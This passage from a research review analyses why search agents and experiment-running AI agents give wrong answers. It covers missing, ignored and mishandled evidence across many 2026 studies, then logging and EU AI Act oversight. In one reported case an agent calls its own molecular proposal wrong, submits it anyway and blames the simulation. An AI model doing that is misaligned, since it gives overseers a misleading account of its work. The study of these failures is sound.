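Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on all 830 questions with the same search engine. Each search returned five documents, with an extract of up to 512 tokens from each, and the agent could open any of them in full. If $D$ is the set of documents that an agent's searches returned and $G$ is the set of gold documents, the two kinds of error are

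$$\text{retrieval gap: wrong answer and } D \cap G = \varnothing$$

$$\text{utilization gap: wrong answer and } D \cap G \neq \varnothing$$

A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong and falls under the same rule as other wrong answers. A language model judges whether each answer is right, but the split between the two gaps comes directly from the human labels.

| Agent | Correct | No answer | Gold documents found | Median searches |
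|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 12.8% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 38.0% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 1.3% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 0.7% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 16.5% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 9.8% | 78.7% | 14 |

Retrieval gaps made up between 51.6% and 64.1% of the errors for five of the agents. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, as utilization gaps made up 52.0% of its errors. Kimi and DeepSeek had almost the same accuracy, so a leaderboard would not show the difference in their errors.

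The result depends heavily on the unfinished runs. Tongyi DeepResearch left 38.0% of the questions unanswered, mostly because its context window filled up, and these runs account for nearly 80% of its errors. Without unfinished runs, retrieval gaps fall from 56.9% to 39.0% of Tongyi's errors and from 48.0% to 24.4% of Kimi's. When these two agents gave a wrong answer, their searches had usually returned at least one gold document.

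Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute Tongyi's drop to unfinished runs that had often found a gold document. But excluding runs that had found one would raise the share of retrieval gaps, and the published percentages imply that about 62% of Tongyi's unfinished runs had found none.

An error counts as a utilization gap rather than a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved at least one gold document, even if it missed the others. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore also divide the errors into finer categories.

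| What the searches returned | Label | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence documents | Directional retrieval gap | The agent was searching in the wrong area |
| Evidence documents, but no gold ones | Last-hop retrieval gap | The agent confirmed some clues but did not reach the answer |
| Some of the gold documents | Boundary utilization gap | Needed evidence may still have been missing |
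| All of the gold documents | True extraction failure | The agent had the sources but did not get the answer from them |

For each agent, 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps were directional, so most began well before the final step. For Kimi, 71.4% of utilization gaps were true extraction failures. For gpt-oss-120b, 43.2% of utilization gaps were boundary cases, so the split between retrieval and utilization gaps may understate how often that agent lacked evidence.

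Even a true extraction failure can be a case of missing evidence, because a search can return a document without putting its full text into the context. The agents opened a median of only one to three documents per question. When Chen and colleagues cut every document to its first 512 tokens, at least one gold document still contained the answer for 86.5% of the questions. For the other 13.5%, an agent that saw only the openings of the gold documents would not have received the answer.

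Some utilization gaps may also be grading problems. In spelling, 19.9% of Kimi's answers marked wrong closely resembled the reference answer, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that cleaning up the formatting would recover roughly that share. That estimate is probably too high, because the similarity measure rates "1986" and "1987" as 75% alike, which would make a wrong year look like a formatting error.

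### What a reader can do with the right documents

To estimate how much better search could help, Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed the search tools and gave GPT-4o the labeled documents directly. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones. The six search agents had averaged 59.5%.

The 28-point difference combines the effect of perfect search with the effect of replacing the agents' own models with GPT-4o as the reader. The remaining 12.5% does not represent questions that the documents cannot answer. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, gpt-4.1 scored 93.49%, and people who reviewed its errors found that the documents contained what it needed. Qwen3-32B scored 83.25%, partly because the documents for 50 questions did not fit into its context window.

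GPT-4o hardly benefited from the other evidence documents, but an agent searching 100,000 documents may need them to work out which page to look for. Every gold document contains the answer, so supplying only the gold documents already narrows the choice.

### Why other studies find different shares

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about where search agents fail. They collected 1,243 failed runs by eight models on five sets of search questions, including BrowseComp. For each run, one annotator marked the step at which it went wrong and chose one main cause, after a language model had suggested some possibilities.

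| Main cause | Share of failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | The agent settles on a candidate that fits only some of the clues |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | The agent never looks for a necessary source |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | The agent accepts a candidate that contradicts a stated condition |
| Unverified source reliance | 16.5% | The agent trusts a search extract without opening the page |
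| Entity-relation misbinding | 11.3% | The agent attaches a fact to someone else with the same name |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | The agent guesses |

Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures, because most do not fall under the search coverage gap, the only category in which the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. However, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures. The true share is probably higher, since exact matching misses answers with different wording, but many of the runs that they attribute to poor use of evidence probably never found the answer.

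The rule for naming the main cause explains much of this. Liang and colleagues look for the earliest error that led the run astray, and treat poor queries and stopping too soon as symptoms of it. Suppose an agent is looking for a person who fits five clues, finds someone who fits three, and spends its remaining searches on that person. Under this rule, the main cause can be candidate mismanagement. Liu, Zhu and colleagues would call the same run a retrieval gap if no gold document appeared in the results. Relying on an unopened source can also count as missing evidence, because the text that would have corrected the agent never entered its context.

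The two studies also cover different runs. Liang and colleagues excluded runs that ended without an answer. In the data from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, such runs were more often retrieval gaps, at least for Tongyi and Kimi. Liang and colleagues also excluded runs in which the decisive evidence was missing because the search engine returned nothing or the pages would not load. Both exclusions probably lower the share of missing evidence in their results.

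The amount of searching matters too. The agents' median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Search coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least, and 16% to 19% among those that searched most. Across the eight agents, the correlation between the median number of tool calls and the share of failures caused by coverage gaps was −0.88. But the amount of searching can't explain the whole disagreement between the studies, because the agents in the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues also searched many times and most of their failures were still retrieval gaps.

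*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp to exploration, meaning that the agent never established a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, another set of questions for agents, exploration accounted for only about 6% of failures, and more failures came from combining the evidence at the end. The paper labels each failure by the earliest stage at which it became unrecoverable. *SearchAuditor* uses a similar rule, but *Explore Before Committing* counts an early commitment to the wrong candidate as an exploration failure. The difference between the two papers' figures therefore comes more from how they label failures than from what the agents did.

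The effect of the task is clearest when the same agent is tested on different benchmarks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, ran one agent with two sets of search tools on BrowseComp-Plus, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On BrowseComp-Plus, the search failed to return a gold page for 42.7% to 46.5% of all questions. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the main failure was answering wrongly after reading a gold page, which happened on 48.2% to 60.1% of the questions. The scoring required an exact match, so some of those answers may have been right but worded differently. Gold pages are easier to find for HotpotQA and MuSiQue because both draw on Wikipedia and have shorter chains of clues.

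Changing the definition can also change the result within a single study. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested four of their agents on the open web, retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors. This test had no labeled documents, so a language model judged whether all the facts an agent had gathered were enough to answer the question. This condition is stricter than finding one gold document, so it probably moved some errors from the utilization gap to the retrieval gap.

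### Why a missing document can be a reasoning error

Before an agent can search, it has to infer what it is looking for from the question and from what it has already read. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe a question whose clues point to Idaho and whose answer is the mountain bluebird. According to one clue, the place borders a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 took this to allow places outside the United States, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away the clues that did not fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and got the right answer. They made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

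If none of GLM's searches returned a page naming the mountain bluebird, the error counts as a retrieval gap under the rule. But the clue was in the question, so it was in the context from the start. GLM mishandled the clue by misreading it, and that would have caused the page to be missing. Because GLM was searching for Indian birds, a better search engine would not have helped.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that retrieval gaps come from the queries. All six agents used the same search engine, yet the share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. The search engine can't explain that difference, although it may still explain why some documents were hard for every agent to find. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a gold document, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

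Runs that started badly rarely recovered with more searching. Agents made 1.9 to 2.9 times as many searches in wrong runs as in correct ones, but they found most of the useful documents early. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of all searches added no new evidence. The higher search counts don't show that long searches cause errors, since an agent that hasn't found the answer has good reason to keep searching.

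Zhou and colleagues tried to keep a search agent from committing too early by having it propose up to five possible directions, search each one separately and then compare the evidence. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. However, running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%. The published scores on this test are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that it has 60 questions. If so, the new method beat the best alternative by one question for each of the three models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making several attempts, and proposing directions in advance may not add much.

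An agent can also miss evidence because it wrongly infers that it has searched enough. *HALT* (2026) examines 511 HotpotQA questions on which a small agent stopped before its search had covered the necessary evidence. Making the agent continue until it had covered that evidence raised its accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Continuing until the search budget ran out gave 31.1%, so the extra searches did not help. Accuracy rose by 26.2 points on questions where the agent found the missing evidence and by 2.7 points on the others. The immediate cause of the errors was missing evidence, but the remedy was to change when the agent stopped.

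Advice about the reasoning can also repair a failed search. Liang and colleagues had an automated auditor diagnose 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6 on a separate set of questions about recent events. They then restarted each run from the step the auditor had identified and added its advice, such as which condition to check again. This corrected 17.4% of the runs, compared with 9.4% for starting again from the beginning and 5.6% for a general instruction to reconsider at the same step. All three methods used the same search engine. But the auditor's labels for the cause of failure match the human annotators' labels only 54.8% of the time, so a corrected run does not show that the auditor's diagnosis was right.

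### Pages that agents find but do not open

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether it is enough for the right page to appear in an agent's search results. They chose about 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions that two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, had answered wrongly from memory. In one condition, they put a gold page at the top of the agent's first search results. The agents opened a page with the decisive information in only 36% to 46% of these runs. The rule that Liu, Zhu and colleagues use would count every error in this condition as a utilization gap, even though the decisive text often never reached the model.

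In another condition, the researchers put the decisive passages directly into the context. Compared with placing the page first, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 18.0 for Nemotron, though with so few questions, Nemotron's gain could be close to zero. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passages from the beginning. When it gave an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right 21 times out of 26.

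Returning more results per search did not clearly improve accuracy. With 20 results instead of five, the agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the gold documents, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a plausible range from −5 to 6.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studies pages that search agents find but don't open. It uses 225 facts that changed after the models were trained, such as athletes' clubs, company officers and drug labels. Each fact has a current value and an outdated one, so an outdated answer is easy to recognize. In one example from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

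With its normal web search, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results (snippets) alone in 53.6% of its runs. The researchers then gave Luna and six other model configurations identical lists of ten results, which always included the page with the current value. With these lists, Luna relied only on snippets in 9.9% of its runs, so the rate depends partly on the search tool. Across the seven configurations, it ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%.

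| How the model reached its answer | Outdated answers |
|---|---|
| Snippets only | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% (8 of 632) |

This comparison does not prove that opening a page prevents errors. The gap partly reflects differences between models, since the least accurate one, Qwen3-8B, also opened pages least often. The question's subject also matters. For the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers to sports questions were outdated. The snippets included the current club for 72% of the sports facts and the old club for 70%, so models must often have seen both. An outdated answer may therefore come from missing evidence or from a poor choice between snippets.

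A further experiment used 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and changed only how the models got the athlete's current Wikipedia page. The researchers either let the model search or put the page in the prompt.

| Model | Confirmed the old club: no evidence | With search | With the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
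| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma's errors with search clearly came from not having the page. It opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and it made no errors when it had the page. Qwen3-8B still failed eight times with the page in its context, so missing evidence can't explain those errors. It confirmed the old club even less often with no evidence at all, possibly because it then rejected or declined to verify almost every claim.

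The question comes before the opened pages in the model's context, so it may be far back by the time the model answers. Walters and colleagues therefore took 157 failed runs in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, and repeated the question after each opened page. This corrected 41 of them (26.1%). Some of those 41 might also have succeeded on a second attempt without the repeated question, but the result suggests that the question's location contributes to some errors.

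### An answer that gains support and then loses it

Walters and colleagues also examined what happens inside three models when they have the right page but repeat the old club. Each prompt began with a list of facts that gave the athlete's former club. One version also contained the current Wikipedia page. The main method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. This gives each token a score, as if the model had to answer at that layer. For each club, the researchers then measured how much adding the page changed its score:

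$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = s(\text{new club} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{new club} \mid \text{no page})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = s(\text{old club} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{old club} \mid \text{no page})$$

Here $s$ is the club's score. In one case, adding the page raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of Qwen3-8B by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96. The model correctly answered that Anthony Gordon plays for Barcelona. The table gives averages over the upper third of the layers. Changes can be compared in size only within a model.

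| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change for the new club | Change for the old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model answered with the old one, but by less than in the successful cases. In the failures of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically ranked above the old one at the start of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. In Gemma's nine failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

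This is some evidence that the models did not ignore the page. The page's effect seems to have been too weak to change the answer, which is closer to mishandling evidence than to ignoring it. However, the prompt stated the old club, so the old answer could have come from the prompt, from training, or from both. The experiment therefore does not isolate a conflict between a new page and what the models learned in training.

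The researchers changed the prompt but not the internal scores, so they could not test whether the late reversal causes the wrong answer. The scores are also an approximate guide to what the model will write, because they track the first tokens of distinctive words in each club's name. In roughly a third to a half of the replies, the model began its answer with a different token, such as a formatting mark or "FC".

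## Experimenting agents that collect evidence but draw the wrong conclusion

Unlike a search agent, which looks for existing evidence, an agent that runs experiments produces its own. Software puts each result straight into the agent's context, so missing evidence usually means that the agent never ran the experiment it needed. In an artificial world, researchers can calculate what every experiment would have shown, including those the agent never ran.

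### What labels on each step can show

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) labeled the traces of scientific agents built on three models. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution. The labels turn each trace into a graph whose points are hypotheses, tests, results and judgments, and whose arrows show which steps informed, tested or contradicted others.

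In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result but didn't use it, meaning that no arrow led from the result to a later conclusion. The agent never revised a hypothesis in 71% of traces, and contrary evidence led to a revision in only 26%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels. They seem to have marked only existing labels as right or wrong, so the review may not have caught arrows that the model failed to draw. Such omissions matter because a result counts as unused when its arrow is missing, and the model was instructed to leave out an arrow when in doubt.

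Other rules probably raise the 68% as well. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files. An arrow can run from a result to a hypothesis or a judgment, but not directly to the next test. An agent that reads a list of files and opens the right one without comment therefore appears to have ignored the list. This may be why the rate was higher in tasks with a known procedure (82%) than in those that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%).

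| Model | Left a result unused | Never revised a hypothesis | Revised after contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 57% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 78% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 82% | 13% |

Claude performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often, but it also left results unused in the most traces. It made the most tool calls, so it had more results to use in the first place. The 71% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it.

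The labeled failures in the published examples can differ considerably. In one, Claude was identifying a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. The list was labeled as unused because the agent then tried structures one by one. But the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on one type of candidate, so the list probably had some influence. In another example, Claude simulated the spectrum of a proposed molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It wrote that the proposal was wrong, then submitted it anyway and blamed the mismatch on the simulation. The agent mishandled this evidence because it considered the result but dismissed it for a poor reason.

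Researchers need to know exactly how the system under study works to determine what an unused result would have implied, which other explanations were still possible, and whether a better experiment existed, because a trace does not show these things.

### A gene network with one hidden fault

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, come closest to a full separation of these possibilities. They gave agents artificial gene networks from a test environment that they describe in *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026). Each network has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on the genes, and three measurable traits that depend on them. The activity $s_i$ of gene $i$ follows the rule

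$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x_i}} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j + c_i + b_i$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$, $c_i$ is the effect of any active signals, $b_i$ is a constant for gene $i$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply genes respond. The software applies the rule repeatedly until the activities settle.

The agent knows neither the rule nor the connections between genes. A fault, either one gene stuck at high or low activity or one signal stuck on, pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block, reduce or boost genes and switch on signals. It must name the fault before trying a treatment, so it cannot infer the fault from a treatment that works. Because all the names are invented, the agent cannot answer from memory.

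Every model restored the healthy traits more often than it found the fault. On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits every time but diagnosed only 55% of the faults. In one session described in *LUCA*, it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. It blocked G012 and every trait returned to normal, but only because this compensated for the real fault, which was that G018 was stuck low.

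*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on another set of artificial systems. GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks in one setting but scored 0.471 out of 1 on recovering the network of causes.

### Whether the agents explored too little

The wrong diagnoses do not seem to result simply from running too few experiments. When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model, accuracy was 26% in sessions with more experiments than the model's median and 29% in those with fewer. Testing a larger share of the genes also made almost no difference. Across models, however, the average number of experiments per session ranged from 7.4 to 24.1, and models that explored more tended to diagnose better.

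These comparisons do not rule out poor exploration. Agents may run more experiments on networks they find difficult, which would hide any benefit of experimenting more. In 108 of the 420 sessions, the agent never changed the faulty gene or signal. All 108 diagnoses were wrong, and they make up over a third of all wrong diagnoses.

A larger budget can also help a great deal. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) reports that agents identified the causal structure of an artificial system 17% of the time with a small budget and 78% of the time with a budget 125 times as large.

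### Whether any experiment could have settled the question

Two faults can produce the same abnormal traits. Gogleva and colleagues therefore simulated every possible fault in each of 60 networks and listed as alternatives the other faults that would put all three traits within 0.10 of their actual starting values. They then simulated every available experiment. An experiment distinguishes two faults if at least one trait would differ by more than 0.10 between them.

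| Alternatives to the true fault | Networks | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 31% |
| Some, and experiments can rule out all of them | 39 | 30% |
| At least one that no available experiment can rule out | 7 | 12% |

The fault could therefore be identified in 53 of the 60 networks. Agents did no better when only one fault fit the starting values than when more than one did, so the need to rule out alternatives does not explain most of the errors.

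A fault counts as "identifiable" here if someone who can simulate the network could identify it. An agent, however, has to learn how the network behaves from the same 31 experiments it uses to find the fault. *LUCA* acknowledges that several networks can fit the same observations but predict different results for new experiments. Some of the 53 faults may therefore have been impossible for an agent to establish within the budget.

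### Evidence that the agents obtained but did not use

In 43 networks, at least one experiment could rule out an alternative. Agents chose such experiments only slightly more often than random selection would (24.1% compared with 19.2%). Even so, they ran at least one in 91% of the sessions on these networks, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. Lack of time rarely explained the errors, because agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first one that distinguished the true fault from an alternative.

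The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because random choices could do about as well. If one experiment in five distinguishes the true fault from an alternative, 12 random experiments will include at least one that does so about 93% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{12}$). One such result may also not be enough. In 15 of the 39 networks where experiments could rule out every alternative, no single experiment could rule out all of them. Some of the 91% must therefore have had only part of the necessary evidence.

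The paper's main example has a similar weakness. An agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result fit the true fault better than a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, it still diagnosed a fault in G008. However, none of its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis met the 0.10 criterion for distinguishing the two faults. It ran a decisive one only afterward, in which a trait measured 0.60, while a fault in G008 would have produced 0.79.

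Faults in signals provide a clearer case. A signal that is stuck on can look like a gene that is stuck high. Switching on the suspected signal tells them apart, because this changes nothing if the signal is already on. *LUCA* reports that agents ran this test before their diagnosis in 36 of 56 sessions with a signal fault. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit, and that was half credit for naming the right signal with the wrong type of fault. (A notice on the paper warns that later fixes to the environment may change some of its results.)

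### Finding the step that fails

To find out why the evidence had so little effect, Gogleva and colleagues showed it to the models directly and gradually removed help. They began with single results, showing each model two possible faults, the trait value each predicted, and the observed value. The model chose the fault that the result supported or answered that the result did not distinguish them. On 69 results that did distinguish the faults, all seven models were right at least 97% of the time. Most were also nearly perfect at judging whether to keep or change a hypothesis the researchers had assigned them. The exception was DeepSeek V3, which kept a correct hypothesis only 74% of the time.

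The models did much worse when a result was uninformative. In 43 further cases, the two predictions differed by no more than 0.03, and the prompt explained that noise of about 0.05 was common. The models recognized in only 30% to 53% of these cases that the result was inconclusive. They usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer to the result. When they started with an assigned hypothesis, they abandoned it without good reason in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model. An agent that treats noise as evidence can abandon a correct diagnosis even if it reads every decisive result correctly.

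The next tests used records from 43 earlier sessions, which included every experiment but stopped just before the diagnosis. The first version gave the model the record, two possible faults, and the values each fault predicted for every experiment. The second version left out the predictions. The third also left out the two faults and asked the model to name the fault on its own. The last column gives each model's accuracy on the same networks when it ran its own experiments.

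| Model | Faults and predictions given | Only faults given | Neither given | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

Accuracy was 88% to 100% with the predictions and 51% to 74% without them, where guessing between the two faults would be right half the time. The experiments and their results were the same in both versions, so the models could find the relevant results in a long record and compare them with a prediction. They struggled to work out what each fault would predict, which points to an inference failure.

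The predictions came from a simulator that knew the whole network, so the comparison doesn't prove that they could be derived from the records alone. But Qwen named the exact fault in 77% of the records when it had to choose from more than 30 possibilities, which is the best evidence that most records contained enough information to identify the fault.

Qwen's result is also hard to explain simply, because it could name the right fault unaided but was right only 53% of the time when choosing between two, which should be easier. It may have diagnosed faults without predicting results, for example by looking for a gene that responded unusually. The record may also have contained a hint, since an agent tends to run extra experiments on the gene it suspects.

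The last two columns of the table show that gathering evidence mattered too. When the weaker models were given another agent's record, Qwen's accuracy rose from 26% to 77% and GPT-4o's from 9% to 37%. Of the 43 records, 42 came from Opus, which had tested every gene in every session. The weaker models apparently reasoned better than their own diagnoses suggested, but had collected poorer evidence. Opus scored 58% both times, so reviewing records that were mostly its own did not help.

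Gogleva and colleagues repeated the first two versions with records from Qwen, and removing the predictions lowered accuracy by the same median of 35 percentage points, so the result doesn't depend on Opus's style of investigation. It may depend on their instruction to reason only briefly and their 1,024-token cap on replies to the full records, which leave little room to work out how 20 genes interact. All seven models also predate the strongest ones available in late 2026. The networks are artificial, and Gogleva and colleagues do not claim the same failure rates would occur in real biology.

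### Testing a suspected cause in both directions

The agents that succeeded had usually both raised and lowered the activity of the gene at fault.

| How the agent tested the true cause | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

The pattern held for every model. Such tests would plausibly help because the two results together give more information about a gene than either does alone. If a gene is stuck high, boosting it should change little, while blocking it should have a large effect.

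But the causation could also run the other way, because an agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it in both directions. Signal faults also exaggerate the contrast slightly, because agents could switch signals on but not off and so couldn't test them both ways. Leaving out those sessions would raise the 4% to at most about 7%. To establish that two-way testing improves diagnosis, researchers would have to assign it to agents at random, whatever gene they suspect.

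Studies of rule-guessing games have a similar limitation. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models proposed examples to discover a hidden rule. Across 1,200 games, failure was much more likely when a larger share of tests were confirming, meaning that the example fit the player's guess. This is again an association, and a confirming test is not always a mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that such a test can still refute the guess if the true rule is narrower.

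### Making agents record and revise their beliefs

One proposed remedy is to make agents write down their hypotheses and update them after each result. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces a system for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2. The system permanently logs every change. In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, lowered the probability to 0.16 after a test, and marked the hypothesis as refuted.

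Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this system with an ordinary planning agent on a question about crystal structures, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit updates to its beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of the transitions from a piece of evidence led directly to an update. The agents therefore followed the protocol, but a tool for updating beliefs will naturally produce more recorded updates. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not measure whether the conclusions were more accurate.

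The agent itself also judges whether its evidence is trustworthy and how far to move each probability. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Those hypotheses may all have been right, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Weaker models used the protocol poorly. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

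Writing down a belief does not make an agent act on it. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* with visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of four cups. Their software calculates exactly which answers remain possible after each step. On one set of puzzles, untrained models gave 64% to 97% of their answers before they had enough evidence, whether or not they wrote down the remaining possibilities. Models often wrote that two cups were still possible and then guessed.

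Sin and colleagues then trained the models to keep collecting evidence while several answers remained possible, which raised accuracy by 17.1% on average. The trained models did better because they more often waited until they had enough evidence to answer. Given the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than the untrained models. Much of the problem in these puzzles was stopping too early, whereas the agents in the gene networks often misinterpreted useful results.

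*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness in the gene-network tests more directly, with a system that calculates predictions for the agent. The agent writes each hypothesis as a program. If it proposes that the force between two objects falls with the cube of their distance, the software can calculate the force this implies for every past experiment. Each result is then labeled as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or having no bearing on it. On two benchmarks, the system improved accuracy by up to 21.0% and 19.9% relative to the best alternative. It also reduced how often agents kept a hypothesis despite recognizing evidence against it.

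The calculated predictions are only part of the reason for these gains, because the system also chooses among four candidate hypotheses and makes the agent review all the evidence before its final answer. Still, the gains are a reason to doubt Ríos-García and colleagues' broader conclusion that better agent software cannot repair these failures by itself. In their data, the choice of software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, but they compared just two simple designs, and neither calculated what a hypothesis would predict.

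## What each kind of error implies for oversight

Overseers, who may be people or other models, check a model's work and decide whether to accept it, correct it or stop the system. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It includes mistakes among the things overseers should look for. The right response to a mistake depends on where the evidence was lost, as the tenant's wrong "no" illustrates.

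| Kind of error | What the overseer can observe | Check that detects it | Repair that fits | Repair that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: clause 21 never reached the model | A log of the context without the clause | Compare the log with the full lease | Better search, or a way to abstain | A model that reasons better about clause 4 |
| Ignored: clause 21 had no influence | The clause in the log | Change the clause and run the model again | A shorter context | A search that returns more pages |
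| Mishandled: the model misread clause 21 | The clause in the log, and perhaps the misreading in the trace | Work out the answer independently | A second reading by someone competent | A search that returns the clause again |

### Missing evidence

A complete log shows whether clause 21 reached the model, but that helps only an overseer who knows the clause exists. An overseer who doesn't can make the same mistake as the model, because clause 4 looks like a full answer. So overseers also need a list of what the model could have read. For a lease, the page numbers may be enough. On the open web, an overseer can only judge whether the searches were sensible.

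The log should contain the exact text the model received, not just the titles of the pages returned by a search. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record called "decision–action lineage", which runs from the source data through retrieval and inference to the action and its effects. It has a separate entry for each time one agent hands work to another. If an agent read clause 21 but left it out of the summary it passed on, this record would show where the clause was dropped.

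If nobody can supply the missing document, the model needs to be able to abstain, and the answer format must allow it. But the model is unlikely to abstain when nothing it has read shows that an exception is missing. In that case it could describe its search along with its conclusion, for example by telling the tenant that it has seen only one page of her lease.

### What EU law will require systems to record

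Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring of the system's operation and monitoring after it goes on the market.

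The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms both dates and explains that legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. An assistant for private tenants would probably fall outside both groups.

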